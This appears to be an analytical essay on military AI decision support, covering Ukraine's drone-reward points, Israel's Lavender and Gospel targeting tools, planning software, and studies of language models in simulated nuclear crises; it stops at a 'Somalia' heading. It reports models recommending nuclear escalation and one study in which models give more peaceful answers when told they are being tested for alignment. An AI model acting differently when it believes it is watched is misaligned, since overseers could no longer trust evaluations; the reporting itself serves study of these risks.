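Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus program, also called ePoints, is the best evidence that a supply rule can change which targets forces attack. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports that units upload video of their strikes to DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield management system, and that specialists at Brave1, a government defense technology agency, verify the results. The units earn points, which they spend on drones and other equipment in an online store, Brave1 Market.

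The scheme began in 2024. At first, units could convert their points into cash, much of which they spent on equipment. In August 2025 the government connected the points directly to the store and to a supply system called DOT-Chain Defence (Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, *Military units have ordered drones worth over UAH 1 billion*, 2025). Mukhina (2026) reported in Euromaidan Press that units had ordered more than $2 billion of equipment by November 2026.

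The full list of point values is classified, but the Lieber Institute's *Gamifying War* (2026) collected some that the press had reported. At a reported 1.3 points per basic attack drone, these values convert into drones as follows.

| Verified result | Points | Basic drones a unit could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier wounded | 8 | 6 |
| Soldier killed | 12 | 9 |
| Drone operator killed | 25 | 19 |
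| Tank destroyed | 40 | 30 |
| Soldier captured with a drone's help | 120 | 92 |

Changes in these point values can change which target a unit prefers. Killing a soldier once earned two points and now earns 12. Suppose a pilot with one drone left has a 10 percent chance of destroying a distant tank, worth 40 points, or a 50 percent chance of killing a nearby soldier. Attacking the tank would earn an average of four points. Attacking the soldier would have earned an average of one point at the old rate but would earn six at the new one, so a unit that wants points would now choose the soldier over the tank.

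Ukrainian officials change the point values for this reason. They raised the reward for killing a soldier from two points to six in 2025 and doubled it that September. On December 4, 2026, the Defense Ministry announced that short-range air defense units would earn five times as many points for hitting a jet-powered attack drone as for a conventional one (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*).

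Mykhailo Fedorov, now defense minister, claimed that the increase from two points to six doubled the number of enemies killed in one month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone operators get game-styled points for Russian kills*. The points probably don't explain all of that. Brave1's chief executive said the shift toward rewarding attacks on soldiers responded to a change on the battlefield, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). Russia was pulling its equipment back from the front and relying more on small groups of infantry. With more soldiers and fewer tanks within reach, Ukrainian drones would probably have killed more soldiers even at the old rate.

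Testimony from the units is more convincing because it concerns which targets soldiers choose. In Business Insider's *Ukraine ‘E-Points’ System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (2026), Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, said the scheme was "absolutely" leading soldiers to pursue different kinds of targets. He thought this was an improvement, because soldiers chose targets that fit Ukraine's strategy over whatever was easiest to hit. A soldier complained in the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* that units attacked already disabled vehicles to earn more points. The two disagree about whether the scheme works well, but both describe attacks that the reward encouraged. That is enough to call the influence documented, although nobody has measured its size.

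Under the scheme, a unit that kills more soldiers gets more drones, which it can use to kill more soldiers, as Fedorov observed in remarks quoted by The Independent. Even a skilled unit could fall behind in a quiet sector, although the scheme only supplements central supply. Units can also earn points without attacking anyone, through reconnaissance, logistics and evacuation missions. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* that data from the scheme helps the state decide what to buy centrally, so the rewards may eventually affect what equipment units with few points receive.

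The Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* concludes that the scheme doesn't appear to violate the law of war, because it rewards attacks that are already lawful, but warns that a reward could affect how soldiers judge a doubtful case. It also emphasizes that the required video helps reviewers by recording what the soldier could see at the time. The large reward for captures also gives units a reason to take prisoners when they can.

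None of this requires AI. Officials set the point values, and human analysts were going through thousands of hits a day when the BBC visited in 2025. Neighboring systems do use AI. Averre reports that Avengers, a detection system, analyzes more than 100,000 battlefield video streams a month, and that a related platform holds about five million labeled images for training target-recognition models. Most of the images came from DELTA, the system to which units upload their strike videos. If units film more of the targets that earn the most points, the models may also be trained on more images of those targets.

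## How do intelligence sorting tools come to nominate targets?

Software that prioritizes intelligence for analysts can also produce a list of people to attack. Suppose an army collects phone records for two million people and matches each phone to a name. A model scores each person by how closely their records resemble those of known fighters, and the software ranks everyone by score. Someone then turns the ranking into a list by choosing a cutoff, and an officer approves or rejects each name on it.

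A scored list of people can be used to sort intelligence or to nominate targets. An analyst may start with the person who has the highest score and look for evidence that they are a fighter. If the army accepts a high score as sufficient evidence, the software is nominating targets.

### Lists before machine learning

Armies kept computerized lists of suspects long before they had such models. In the Phoenix program of the late 1960s and early 1970s, the United States and South Vietnam tried to identify members of the Viet Cong's political organization and capture, recruit or kill them. Local offices gathered names from informants, prisoners and captured documents. From 1969, staff entered suspects into a central computer system, which recorded details such as each person's position in the organization. William Colby, who had overseen American support for the program, told Congress in 1971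 that more than 20,000 suspects had been killed, most of them in ordinary military operations.

The computer stored, sorted and counted names that people had supplied. The names could be wrong, because an informant could lie to settle a grudge and officials with monthly quotas had reason to accept weak evidence. But each suspect's name had to come from a person or document. Newer tools match and score a whole population, so they can list someone whom nobody has accused.

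### What Israel's tools take in and put out

Israel's military has used three tools in Gaza that together cover most of the steps from collection to attack. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings, Lavender rates people, and Where's Daddy? alerts an officer when a marked person arrives at a particular place. Much of the public detail comes from Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Its sources were six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets.

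The Israeli military wanted such tools because it kept running out of targets. RUSI describes a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts whose job was to fill a "bank" of targets before a war began. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, has said that it used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new machine produced 100 in one day, half of which the military attacked. That is 730 times the old daily rate, although it compares a day of war with whole years.

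Gospel combines surveillance data from many sources and suggests structures that may have a military use. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites media reports that Gospel's suggestions include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian buildings that the military attacks to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas. RUSI at first thought that Gospel might only flag areas of interest and leave people to create the target. It later acknowledged that the reports on Lavender had challenged many of its assumptions.

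More is known about how Lavender works. In a 2023 lecture, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that the military had first used in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The tool uses positive-unlabeled learning. Engineers give the model examples of people whom the military already considers militants. Everyone else is unlabeled and could be a militant or a civilian. The model learns which features are more common among the examples, then rates the rest of the population by those features. Lavender reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100.

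A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200 lists some features that could raise a person's score in such a system, including belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. The last two are poor evidence of militancy in a war. On October 13, 2023, Israel told more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave their homes. If the system still counted moves and new phones against people, the evacuation would have raised the scores of civilians.

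The choice of training examples also affects whom the software nominates. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defense workers. A model trained on them would learn to identify people who communicate like rescue workers, possibly with great accuracy.

Where's Daddy? takes the names of marked people, tracks the location of their phones and sends an alert when one of these people seems to have entered a place such as the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm other technical details. The target may not have the phone. One of Abraham's sources said that many mistakes occurred because a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. The target may also move after the alert. Another source described a target who was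 home at 8 p.m. but had moved to a different house by the time the air force bombed his home at 3 a.m.

Other software estimated how many civilians were inside a house. According to Abraham's sources, it took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighborhood that had left. If half the neighborhood had left, it counted five people in a house where ten had lived. That may be a fair average for a district, but families tend to leave or stay together, so any one house could easily be empty, or hold all ten residents and some relatives who had fled there.

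### How a score became an approval

Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars the military bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and that officers checked several kinds of evidence before marking one as a target. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the military decided that it could bomb any member of Hamas's military wing at home. Analysts had never tracked most of the junior members, and there were too many to research by hand.

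The military first used Lavender as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The military then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, mainly confirming from the voice that the person was a man, because Hamas's military wing has no women. Civilian harm was then estimated before the strike.

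The cutoff score also changed with the demand for targets. B. said that superiors shouted for more targets, and that on days with too few, the military attacked people with lower scores. Another source once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone of his rank to make alone.

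If these accounts are accurate, Lavender had decision-relevant autonomy during those weeks. A man above the cutoff would almost always go forward to the estimate of civilian harm, and a man below it would not, even if their files were otherwise the same. This was a change in how much checking Lavender required, not function creep. The commander's book had advocated a "target machine" two years earlier, and the military approved Lavender's wider use after a test.

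### What the figures imply

The three best-known figures about Lavender are less reliable than they seem when quoted together. B. said that the system marked 37,000 people at its peak, and that the number changed constantly with the cutoff. The 20-second review time describes his own practice, and the 10 percent error rate comes from a single sample. Combining the figures therefore illustrates the scale but doesn't give an actual count.

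| Time spent on each of 37,000 names | Total | Ten people working eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | under 3 days |
| 10 minutes | 6,167 hours | 77 days |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 463 days |

Tal Mimran, a former legal officer in the Israeli reserves, told the Associated Press that a team of up to 20 people once needed a day or more to review and approve a single airstrike. Twenty people working for eight hours put in 160 hours, only a little less than it would have taken to check the entire Lavender list at B.'s pace. But approving a strike involves more than deciding whether someone is a militant.

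An error rate of 10 percent means that 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the number could be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000. The checkers also tested for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its military wing. If they counted police officers as correct results, the number of marked people who were not fighters would be higher. These figures don't show how many of the wrongly marked people the military attacked, and checking for a man's voice could not have caught the men who were wrongly marked.

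A 90 percent success rate would be impressive for this kind of search. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so 3,700 false marks would mean that Lavender wrongly marked only about one in 600 people who were not militants. But if a lower cutoff raised that error rate to one in 200, Lavender would wrongly mark more than 11,000 people. The military tested Lavender once and, by B.'s account, kept moving the cutoff, so the test result may not have held.

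### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) calls the claim that AI autonomously selects its targets "completely false". Its account of Lavender and Gospel, last updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that connects existing intelligence about members of armed groups. The IDF says that neither a listing in Lavender nor a suggestion from Gospel can be the only basis for a target. A trained analyst must independently examine the intelligence and identify the target, and an authorized intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after weighing legal advice and the expected harm to civilians from that attack.

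The evidence favors the journalists' claim that Lavender scores people. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military denied using AI to predict whether someone was a terrorist. But the Unit 8200 lecturer had said of his tool's output, "We rank the results and determine the threshold", and an intelligence officer separately told the Associated Press that Lavender ranked people from 0 to 100.

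It is much harder to say how carefully people checked the results. Abraham's sources were six anonymous officers whose claims Fortune (2024) could not verify, and they can't speak for every targeting room. Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports of reviews that lasted seconds. The IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, and a required check may become a formality when superiors are demanding more targets. The two accounts disagree about what people did with the tools' results, though *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) finds that they largely agree on what the tools do. The military has not published the review records that could settle much of this.

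Both accounts include a case for the software. The military argues that it gives analysts more complete and current information, which reduces mistakes. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. His worry about human judgment is reasonable, but by his own account people still chose the cutoff and the number of civilians they were willing to kill, during the same weeks of grief and anger.

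### Translation software in target files

Lavender and Gospel were built to find targets, but ordinary office software for transcription and translation can also affect who becomes a target, at a much earlier step.

The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that Israel's military used Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe, translate and search intercepted calls and messages. Staff could then compare the results with the military's own targeting systems. The military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times as high as in the week before the October 7 attack. That figure measures total use, most of which may have been unrelated to targets.

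One intelligence officer described two errors. In the first, a machine translation into Hebrew used the wrong meaning of an Arabic word that can mean either "payment" or the grip on a grenade launcher's tube. The person checking the translation missed the mistake at first. The officer happened to be there and noticed it, but otherwise people who were only talking about payments could have ended up on target lists. In the second, the only incriminating evidence in several people's files was a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals". It was an exam list with the names of at least 1,000 high school students, and the system had treated the students as potential militants.

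The officer said he caught both mistakes, so neither is a documented case of a wrongful attack. He did not say which company's software made them. The mistakes still show how an error can get past a later check. An analyst who opens a profile sees a suspicious sentence in Hebrew and has to take an extra step to hear the original call.

The military replied that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call used to identify a target, and that its AI tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy". A Washington Post investigation reprinted by NZ Herald described an audit that found errors in the military's Arabic-language tools, which gives some reason for doubt. Mistakes may also spread further than before. In Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*, an Israeli colonel said of the 2026 fighting in Iran and Lebanon that everyone from headquarters to the individual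 soldier or pilot now had the same system with the same data.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had no partnership with Israel's military, which bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft. Microsoft declined to comment at the time, but in May 2025 it confirmed that it provided Israel's defense ministry with AI services, including translation. It said it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. The company had interviewed employees and read documents. These sources could establish what it sold, but are unlikely to show how an analyst used a translated call.

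That September, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit in the ministry (Smith, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The company had found support for press reports that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of civilians, so the decision was not based on targeting. The cutoff may have had little effect. According to Lawfare, Israeli officials told local media that Unit 8200 had expected it and had already backed up its data.

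### Reports that no analyst wrote

American intelligence has begun to automate a later step, writing the report. In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said the agency was already distributing some AI-generated products. They used a standard template, and "no human hands" helped fill it in or send it out. The agency also planned to supply combatant commands with entirely machine-generated intelligence by June 2026, but it is unclear whether it met that date.

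A software-generated imagery report might state that an airfield holds 14 aircraft, five more than the day before. For routine counts, software may well be as accurate as a tired analyst, and it frees analysts to work on harder images. The risk depends on who receives the report. Another analyst will probably look at the image before anyone acts on the count. But if the report goes straight to a targeting cell, the first person to judge whether the shapes in the image are aircraft may be the officer who is proposing to bomb them.

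## Can planning tools and office assistants push a crisis toward escalation?

A wrong name on a target list can get an innocent person killed, but a bad plan or false warning in a crisis between states could do much more harm. Leaders might respond to it by escalating, which means using more force, threatening it or widening the conflict. Nadibaidze and colleagues list the analysis of possible plans, early warning and simulation among the strategic uses of AI decision support, all of which are staff work done well before anyone aims a weapon.

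### How software drafts a plan

Military staff call an outline plan a course of action. To produce one, software needs the commander's goal, the available forces with their fuel and weapons, what is known about the enemy, and any limits, such as a ban on crossing a border. Much of this information comes from supply and readiness databases. The software then generates many plans. An optimization program searches through combinations of aircraft, weapons, routes and times, while a language model writes plans as text. Next, the software scores each plan with a formula or runs it through a simulation. Staff look at the highest-scoring plans and usually show the commander a few.

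The scoring formula can decide whether the top plan is a provocative one. Suppose a hostile navy is blocking a strait, and a headquarters wants to reopen it within three days. The software compares three plans with this formula:

score = chance of success − weight × chance of a wider war

| Plan | Chance of success | Chance of a wider war | Score at weight 0 | Score at weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
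| Keep negotiating | 20% | 2% | 20 | 16 |
| Escort ships through | 60% | 10% | 60 | 40 |
| Bomb the coastal missiles | 85% | 35% | 85 | 15 |

Bombing ranks first if the weight is below 1, escorting if it is between 1 and 5, and negotiating if it is above 5. Most governments would probably consider a wider war much more than five times as bad as a few more days of blockade, but a contractor may have set the weight long before the crisis, for a different kind of problem.

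The chance of a wider war is the hardest number to estimate because there have been few comparable crises to learn from. A program designed to match weapons to targets may not estimate it, which has the same effect as giving that risk no weight.

### Thunderforge and the DASH experiments

The best-known American project of this kind is Thunderforge. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for it. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Thunderforge would combine Scale AI's software agents with Anduril's Lattice platform and Microsoft's language models. The agents would "simulate wargaming and planning scenarios and refine proposed courses of action", according to the announcement quoted by MeriTalk. The American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to be the first to use it to plan campaigns, allocate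 resources across a region and make strategic assessments (Defense One, 2025).

The Indo-Pacific command later said it was about to use its Thunderforge work in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*. This is evidence of a prototype reaching a headquarters exercise, but it doesn't show that anyone has used Thunderforge in a real crisis.

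The US Air Force has published more figures for its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which companies build planning tools in a few weeks and military crews test them. The Air Force claimed that in the first experiment, held in the summer of 2025, AI made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes.

In the second, human staff and the software chose weapons and aircraft for a set of targets. The staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, making it about 400 times faster per plan. But a general on the program told reporters that some of the software's plans would not have worked (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

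The Air Force's own account sounds more positive. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true if the human plans also had many faults. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. For one algorithm, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and the Air Force said a single adjustment would have raised that above 90 percent. At 70 percent, about 90 of the 300 solutions to each problem would be invalid.

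The software had its best results in the third experiment, in the fall of 2025. Ninety-seven percent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent of the human plans, and the tools took less than a minute while people took about 19 minutes (Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*).

The experiment's conditions put the human planners at a disadvantage. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, said the organizers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. The participants also had to work without their usual classified data and remember about 20 pages of briefing material under time pressure. The company with the best tool, meanwhile, had cleaned up every spreadsheet beforehand.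 Organizers added the weather by hand, so this was only a limited test of the kind of error that had appeared in the second experiment. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces can carry out.

The software also saves less time once people check its work. If checking a plan takes five minutes, an officer would need 50 minutes to check the ten plans that the software wrote in eight seconds.

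"Viable" in these experiments means that a plan could work with the available forces. A plan to bomb an enemy's early-warning radar could be viable and still convince the enemy that a nuclear attack was coming. A commander can therefore learn little about the risk of escalation from the published percentages.

The experiments continued in May 2026, when the Air Force combined several companies' tools in one event. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early data again showed much faster decisions. The service presented the event as a way to "accelerate the kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it (Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). A later experiment put a Space Force member in charge of a mixed crew and tested a way to get new tools to operators quickly (Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*).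 If that works, tools could move from a promising demonstration to real use very quickly.

### From office assistant to campaign planning

GenAI.mil began much further from combat. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025, at first with Google's Gemini, to help its staff with research, documents and other everyday tasks. It could handle sensitive but unclassified information.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9, 2026, which also called for "any lawful use" contracts, listed GenAI.mil among seven priority projects and sought to extend access to higher classification levels. Another of the seven, Agent Network, covers AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A separate project covers agents for office work. The strategy is good evidence of what the Pentagon wants, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon has used Agent Network to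 plan a campaign.

Some of the shift from office work to combat support has already happened. GenAI.mil is in use, and commercial models run inside the Maven Smart System, so a company's model can answer office questions on one platform and support targeting on another. This is planned expansion more than function creep, since the strategy openly named the combat uses.

An assistant could affect a crisis while doing ordinary office work. Suppose an intelligence report concludes that a neighbor's troop movements are "probably an exercise, although preparation for an attack cannot be excluded". An official asks for a one-line summary, and the assistant writes, "Preparation for an attack cannot be excluded." Every word is accurate, but a minister who reads only that line will be more worried than the analyst was. Human aides make the same mistake, but many offices may now use the same model,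 so several summaries could have the same slant and seem to confirm one another.

### RYaN

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union tried to detect preparations for war from routine signs. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war and ordered a worldwide search for evidence. The program was called RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

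Many of the signs were mundane, and KGB officers in London had to count lit windows at the Ministry of Defence at night and watch for changes in blood donation. Moscow wanted to know whether the price paid to donors was rising, apparently unaware that British donors are unpaid. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, said his colleagues sent alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow could then treat the reports as confirmation of its fears.

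The KGB also had a computer model, based on the theory that the United States might be tempted to attack if it got far enough ahead. According to a 1990 American intelligence review, declassified in 2015, the model weighed about 40,000 factors and scored Soviet strength against American strength, which was set at 100. Soviet officials considered a score of 60 to 70 safe, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45.

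Historians disagree about how much this mattered. The dispute centers on Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. During the exercise, the Soviet Union put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. The 1990 review concluded that the United States may have unintentionally put relations on "a hair trigger", and Nate Jones, who published a book on the exercise in 2016, also considers the danger real. A 1984 American intelligence estimate, however, judged that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. The historian Simon Miles, who used Warsaw Pact archives, argued in 2020 that the exercise came nowhere near causing a war and that RYaN was still at an early stage in 1983.

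If Miles is right, the computer can't have contributed much to the alert. Gordievsky's account better supports the narrower claim that officers reported weak signals because the system required them to, and a faster computer would not have corrected that.

### From a supply forecast to a visible alert

Modern software could monitor far more possible signs of an attack than the KGB did, including fuel deliveries, rail traffic, hospital supplies and aircraft repairs. An army can hardly attack without moving fuel and ammunition, so these signs are worth monitoring, but armies also move both for exercises and sometimes to defend themselves.

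Attacks, like the few hostile vehicles among 10,000, are so rare that most alarms would be false. If a rival prepares an attack in one week out of 1,000, a program that detects 95 percent of real preparations and raises an alarm in 1 percent of ordinary weeks would produce about ten false alarms for each true one. A careful analyst would treat an alarm as a reason to look more closely.

The danger grows if the alarm leads to action the other side can see. A commander might disperse aircraft, fill fuel tanks and move munitions out of storage so that a surprise attack can't destroy them. The rival's software then detects fuel and munitions being moved. Its commander takes similar precautions, which make the first alarm seem correct.

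If each visible alert has the same probability *p* of provoking another, the average number of further alerts after the first is:

further alerts = p ÷ (1 − p)

If each alert has a 50 percent chance of triggering another, the first leads to one more on average, and at 90 percent it leads to nine. Software could raise that chance by detecting small movements that people once missed, or by leaving diplomats less time to call and ask about them.

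An AI supply forecast could also make escalation less likely. A good one might show that a rival's forces have fuel for a week-long exercise but not for an invasion, and a commander who trusts it may decide to do nothing. Both sides can also announce exercises or take less visible precautions. There seems to be no documented case of an AI supply forecast setting off an escalation, so this remains only a possible way for back-office AI to affect a crisis.

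### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested more directly whether language models recommend escalation. The most dramatic results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced a choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

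Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield use, appeared in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times. Gemini chose one, and accidents turned lesser nuclear choices by GPT-5.2 into the other two. No model picked any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

Deadlines seemed to make nuclear use much more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne warns that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Even so, a model that seems cautious in a test without a deadline may not stay cautious when a user says time is running out.

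In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less nuclear use. They work at CSIS and Scale AI, the lead contractor for Thunderforge, but they tested general models, not Thunderforge. Experts wrote 151 nuclear policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers had eight models choose from a fixed list of options and asked every version of each question five times.

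In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that involved threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Almost all of these were threats. Nuclear use appeared in no more than 2 percent of any model's answers, and in none of Claude's.

The two studies count different things, which explains some of the gap between 95 percent and 2 percent. Payne counted games in which at least one nuclear weapon was used, and an average game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include it:

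1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

An overall chance of 95 percent would require a chance of about 9 percent per decision. Payne's models were therefore probably more likely to use nuclear weapons, but the difference is much smaller than the headline figures suggest. A small risk in each recommendation can become a large one if leaders consult a tool many times during a crisis.

The models look less unusual when compared with people. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models and groups of American graduate students the same briefings and choices in four simulations, including crises over Taiwan and the Arctic. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, and the increase was largest for Gemini and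 Claude.

The models' stated reasons for their choices were mostly stability, cooperation and reducing risk, so an officer who read only those reasons might miss how forceful the recommended action was.

Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five earlier models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as the leaders of invented countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five showed some initial escalation and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action, although peaceful actions were more common. It also reports that Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar results with 12 newer models. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The tendency to escalate has therefore lasted through several generations of models, but its strength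 varies greatly with the test.

### Artificial scenarios

Payne's rules encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a large enough lead won the game. Both sides lost forces in the fighting, but territory decided the winner, however many civilians would have died. The models saw the results of earlier turns, so they could learn that restraint lost ground. The briefings also described one of the leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of high risk. Payne had each model play both leaders and found that its style persisted, which suggests that the descriptions don't fully explain its behavior. But the 95 percent figure comes from this game, and a real government would lose far more than territory in a nuclear war.

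Fixed lists of answers can also distort results. Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 19 percent of their answers to the escalation questions. Across all four policy areas, most of the alternatives the models proposed resembled their usual answers. Of the 12 that did not, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful. The original list may have made the models look slightly too aggressive, although the sample is too small to be sure.

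Artificial tests can also make models look too peaceful. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 their willingness to start a war to change another government's policy. The average rating was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the prompt began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". Every model's rating dropped, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

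The added sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of winning had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 when it was included. A military that announces a safety test in its prompt could therefore approve a model that gives quite different advice in normal use. However, these scores measure stated willingness on a scale, so an average of 20.7 doesn't mean the models would start a war a fifth of the time.

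### Missing staff

In most of these simulations, a model's answer immediately becomes a country's action. Real leaders have advisers, allies and lawyers, and can ignore the software. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and a proposed US law would ban AI from deciding to launch them. Humans would still have formal control if software only wrote the options or the threat assessment.

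Little is known about whether a model's advice would change a leader's decision. One experiment outside the military suggests that people can like AI advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity after talking to ChatGPT, another person or no one. Neither kind of advice changed how much they chose to give. But people already know how much they value £97, whereas a leader in a crisis may know very little about what the other side is planning. In the experiments on military decision support, advice had its largest effects when people couldn't check the answer themselves.

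A better test would give a language model to half of the experienced crisis teams in a study and compare the two groups' decisions. Solopova and colleagues compared models with students, but the students did not use the models. Jensen and colleagues call for research on how people and models make such decisions together.

### Dependence on prompts

Small changes to a question can change the advice. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 percent when advising the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by up to 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek but had no significant effect on most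 models.

Other studies have found the same sensitivity. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulated dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the prompt emphasized coercion, while an emphasis on norms strongly reduced escalation. The study counted harsh rhetoric and economic pressure as escalation, so its results are not mainly about war. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) kept the scenario fixed and changed only the language. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The scenario was extreme because the other country had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, but all nine took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

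This sensitivity makes it hard to call a model aggressive or peaceful. It is also a problem for a headquarters, where tired officers under pressure will word their questions differently. One might ask how to "respond to an existential threat" and another how to "manage the incident", and neither would see the other's answer.

A model can give different advice even when the question is worded identically. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers to a question agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer who asks once can't see that variation. Asking several times would reveal it, but a consistent answer could still be a bad one. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios, and it also chose nuclear use most often.

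## What does the record of civilian harm show?

Simulated crises have no casualties to count, but the US military has used some AI support tools in real operations for nine years. Their supporters argue that better information helps forces hit the right target and spare the people nearby. A Palantir spokesperson quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Critics reply that faster targeting means more strikes and less time to check each one. Both could be right, because the death toll is the product of two numbers:

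civilian deaths = number of strikes × average civilian deaths per strike

Better information should lower the average number of civilian deaths per strike. Speed should raise the number of strikes, and also the average if people become careless. An army that uses software to attack ten times as many targets has to cut deaths per strike by 90 percent to keep total civilian deaths the same.

### Somalia

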